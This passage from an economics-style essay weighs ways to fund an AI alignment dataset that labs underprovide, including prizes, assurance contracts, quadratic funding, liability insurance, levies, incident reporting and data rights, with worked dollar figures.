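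For the $30 million dataset, donors could add $3 million to each $3 million licence. Five licences would bring the vendor $30 million, half of it from donors. If only three labs bought one, the vendor would receive $18 million and lose $12 million. Donors would pay nothing if the vendor failed to meet the requirements, so the payments for success also have to cover that risk. With a 75% chance of success, the vendor would need $40 million when it succeeded to break even on average, and donors would have to add $5 million to each of the five licences.

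The hardest part is specifying quality before the data exists. A contract could require an independent laboratory to train several models with and without the data, then compare them on a hidden test. Suppose the data is meant to halve the rate of a failure that occurs once in 10,000 attempts. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, the laboratory would need about 470,000 attempts with the data and another 470,000 without it. At 10 cents each, the attempts would cost about $94,000, a small part of the budget.

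The contract should also cover the cost of having specialists read a random sample of the data, because a vendor could otherwise write data that improves results on the hidden test and little else. Under Kremer's design, users also pay part of the price, so that nobody buys a product they don't want. This check is weaker for alignment data, since labs may not much care about failures that mainly hurt other people. And if nobody can write a representative test, as with rare catastrophes, the buyer can't reliably measure the results it has promised to pay for.

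### Pledges that depend on other pledges

Some projects fail because each backer worries about paying while the others don't. An assurance contract removes that risk by collecting pledges only if they reach a target, as the crowdfunding site Kickstarter does. The labs' pledges alone can't reach $30 million, so a donor also has to join. If the donor offers $15 million and the contract requires $3 million from every lab, no lab can get the data by letting the others pay.

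A lab that expects the plan to fail still has no reason to sign. In 1998 the economist Alexander Tabarrok proposed a "dominant assurance contract". If the pledges miss the target, the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged. The table shows one lab's gain when the bonus is $100,000.

| | All four other labs pledge | At least one other lab refuses |
|---|---|---|
| This lab pledges | $1 million (data worth $4 million for $3 million) | $100,000 bonus |
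| This lab refuses | Nothing | Nothing |

Pledging is better in both cases. If all five labs see this, they all pledge, the dataset gets made and the organiser never pays the bonus. In experiments Tabarrok published with Timothy Cason and Robertas Zubrickas in 2021, such bonuses could raise the success rate of crowdfunding campaigns by half or more.

The organiser has to know roughly what the data is worth to each lab. If one lab values it at only $2 million, that lab will refuse, and the organiser will owe the other four $400,000. The contract also has to be a final offer, because a lab that thinks the donor will come back with $18 million might give up the bonus and wait.

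This arrangement is promising for a handful of labs because they are easy to identify and the bonus is small compared with the project's cost. It still needs a donor, but the donor can avoid paying unless the labs pay too.

### Quadratic funding

Quadratic funding uses many people's gifts to decide how to spend a central pool of money. Vitalik Buterin, Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl proposed it in 2018. If c₁, c₂ and so on are the gifts to a project, then

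funding = (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)²

Five gifts of $1 million each produce $25 million in funding, of which the pool pays $20 million. The pool adds nothing to a single gift of $5 million. The formula therefore gives more to projects with many supporters, which are more likely to be public goods.

It also corrects the incentive to give too little. Let S be the sum of the square roots. An extra dollar from one giver raises total funding by S/√c, where c is that giver's own gift. If the giver values each dollar of funding at v, it will keep giving until

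v × S/√c = 1, or equivalently v = √c/S

The givers' values of √c/S add up to 1, so the last dollar of funding is worth a total of one dollar to them. This is Samuelson's condition.

For the $30 million dataset, the labs would have to give $1.2 million each, or $6 million in total, and the pool would add $24 million. That $24 million is well over the $10 million minimum, so the method needs a generous government or foundation. The formula also counts only people who give, so if the outsiders who would get $40 million of protection have never heard of the dataset, their interests don't affect the result.

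If they do give, the gifts can be small. About 1,730 people giving $10 each, or $17,300 in total, would produce the whole $30 million. But a vendor could do the same with 1,730 false accounts, or by asking friends to give and paying them back. Quadratic funding therefore needs strict identity checks and a cap on what each project can receive. Even then it can't stop real people from coordinating their gifts, and we should expect somebody to try with $30 million at stake.

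### Making labs pay for harm

Liability can raise the missing money by making the labs care about more of the benefit. If they have to compensate outsiders for a share s of the harm, the dataset is worth

$20 million + s × $40 million

to the labs. This reaches $30 million when s is 25%. A vendor that can keep non-payers from using the data could then sell it to all five labs for $6 million each, without a donor.

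Courts would need to work out which model caused the harm, which is easier for bad advice than for a cyberattack that used several tools. The lab also has to be able to pay. A company with $10 billion can cover at most a tenth of the damage from a $100 billion catastrophe, and lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof". If all five labs were in that position and all the harm came from such catastrophes, the dataset would be worth only $24 million to them. The problem is worst for the dangers that customers won't pay to prevent.

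Compulsory insurance can add money beyond the lab's own assets. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that it could also pay for safety research, which companies neglect because the costs come first and competitors share the results. Insurers have funded such research in other industries. Trout proposes a narrow requirement to insure against AI catastrophes, and a single specialised insurer for the few largest developers, preferably a mutual owned by its policyholders.

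One insurer may be better than several. Suppose insurance covers half the harm to outsiders, so the dataset would save $20 million in claims. If five insurers each cover one lab, each saves only $4 million and has the same reason to free-ride as the labs. A mutual that covers all five labs saves the whole $20 million. It could put that towards the dataset and ask the labs for $2 million each.

Insurance can also make labs less careful, since somebody else pays for accidents. Trout responds that insurers can make the lab bear part of the loss, inspect its work and charge more for bad practices. But Trout notes that insurers have sometimes underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. An AI insurer would have few past catastrophes on which to base its prices, and it may struggle to tell whether a dataset has reduced its claims. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting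 Company, which may benefit if more developers need insurance.

### Levies and incident reports

A levy is simpler because nobody has to trace an accident or put a price on risk. Assuming the labs have combined revenue of $100 billion, a levy of 0.01% would raise the missing $10 million. American producers already pay a compulsory $1 per head of cattle towards shared research and marketing. A levy on labs would solve free riding by legally requiring them all to contribute, an arrangement similar to the joint payment that would benefit Tsoy's clients.

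The fund would need a law and someone competent to spend the money. The law should reserve the money for gaps such as rare dangers and neglected languages, because labs that controlled it might spend it on data they would have bought anyway.

Governments can also require labs to share what they learn from accidents. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act also requires incident reports from developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

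Under these laws, information goes to governments, which doesn't necessarily help another lab train a safer model. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) treats incident reporting and information sharing as separate tools for this reason. A regulator could combine the two by removing private details and passing useful records to other developers. Felstead favours an antitrust exemption for such exchanges, modelled on the one Congress gave in 2015 to companies that share information about cyber threats.

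Shared incident records could lower the cost of a dataset, though they don't raise money. If they replaced a third of the work in the $30 million dataset, the cost would fall to $20 million, which the labs might just agree to pay. But most reports are probably too brief to replace that much work, because a summary of what went wrong is much less useful for training than the full record of what the model did.

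### Stronger rights over data

If copying were the main obstacle, stronger property rights would help. The European Union tried this in 1996 with a special right for databases. A company that invests substantially in a database can stop others from taking a substantial part of its contents for 15 years, even if the contents are facts that copyright doesn't protect.

The European Commission's first evaluation, in 2005, found no proof that the right had increased production. A directory of databases listed 3,095 from the EU in 2004, almost the same as the 3,092 it listed in 1998, when the first countries had put the right into force. The number had risen to 4,085 in between, a temporary boom that either the right or the internet bubble may have encouraged. A second evaluation, in 2018, again found no evidence that the right had been fully effective in stimulating investment. The Commission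 left it in place both times, partly because companies had come to rely on it.

The right may not even cover much alignment data. In 2004 the EU's highest court ruled that money spent on creating data doesn't count towards the required investment, but money spent on finding or checking existing data does. A vendor that pays experts to write new prompts is mostly creating data.

Stronger rights would not get the $30 million dataset made, because the vendor still couldn't charge the outsiders the dataset protects. Such rights could help with data that labs want and can easily copy from each other.

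### Paying for data that must stay restricted

Several of these arrangements won't work for dangerous data. An open prize is the worst choice, because the losers keep what they made and have earned nothing from it. Suppose ten teams enter, each with a 0.3% chance of leaking data that could do $2 billion of harm. The expected harm is about $60 million, as much as the dataset is worth. Quadratic funding is also unsuitable, since the public can't judge a collection of attacks that it isn't allowed to see.

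A small club works better when its members already hold similar material. A mutual insurer could also work, because it would need confidential access to the labs' safety records anyway. Neither is likely to share the data with careful outsiders unless required to. A levy could pay a public institute to hold the data and vet researchers, and would give the institute a steadier income than short grants do.

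A funder can make an advance purchase commitment safe by approving a few suppliers beforehand and having them deliver to one secure institution. Assurance contracts can work the same way if only vetted labs make pledges. The funder then pays for access to what is produced with the data, such as a test score or a trained classifier, and the labs don't need copies of the data.

New technology may make this easier. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind trial of private tests in cryptographically secure environments, which are meant to keep a model from seeing the questions in advance. A test maker could charge for each run there and still sell the same test to the next lab. That solves part of the problem for tests, but a lab that wants to train on dangerous examples still has to get its model and the data into the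 same place.
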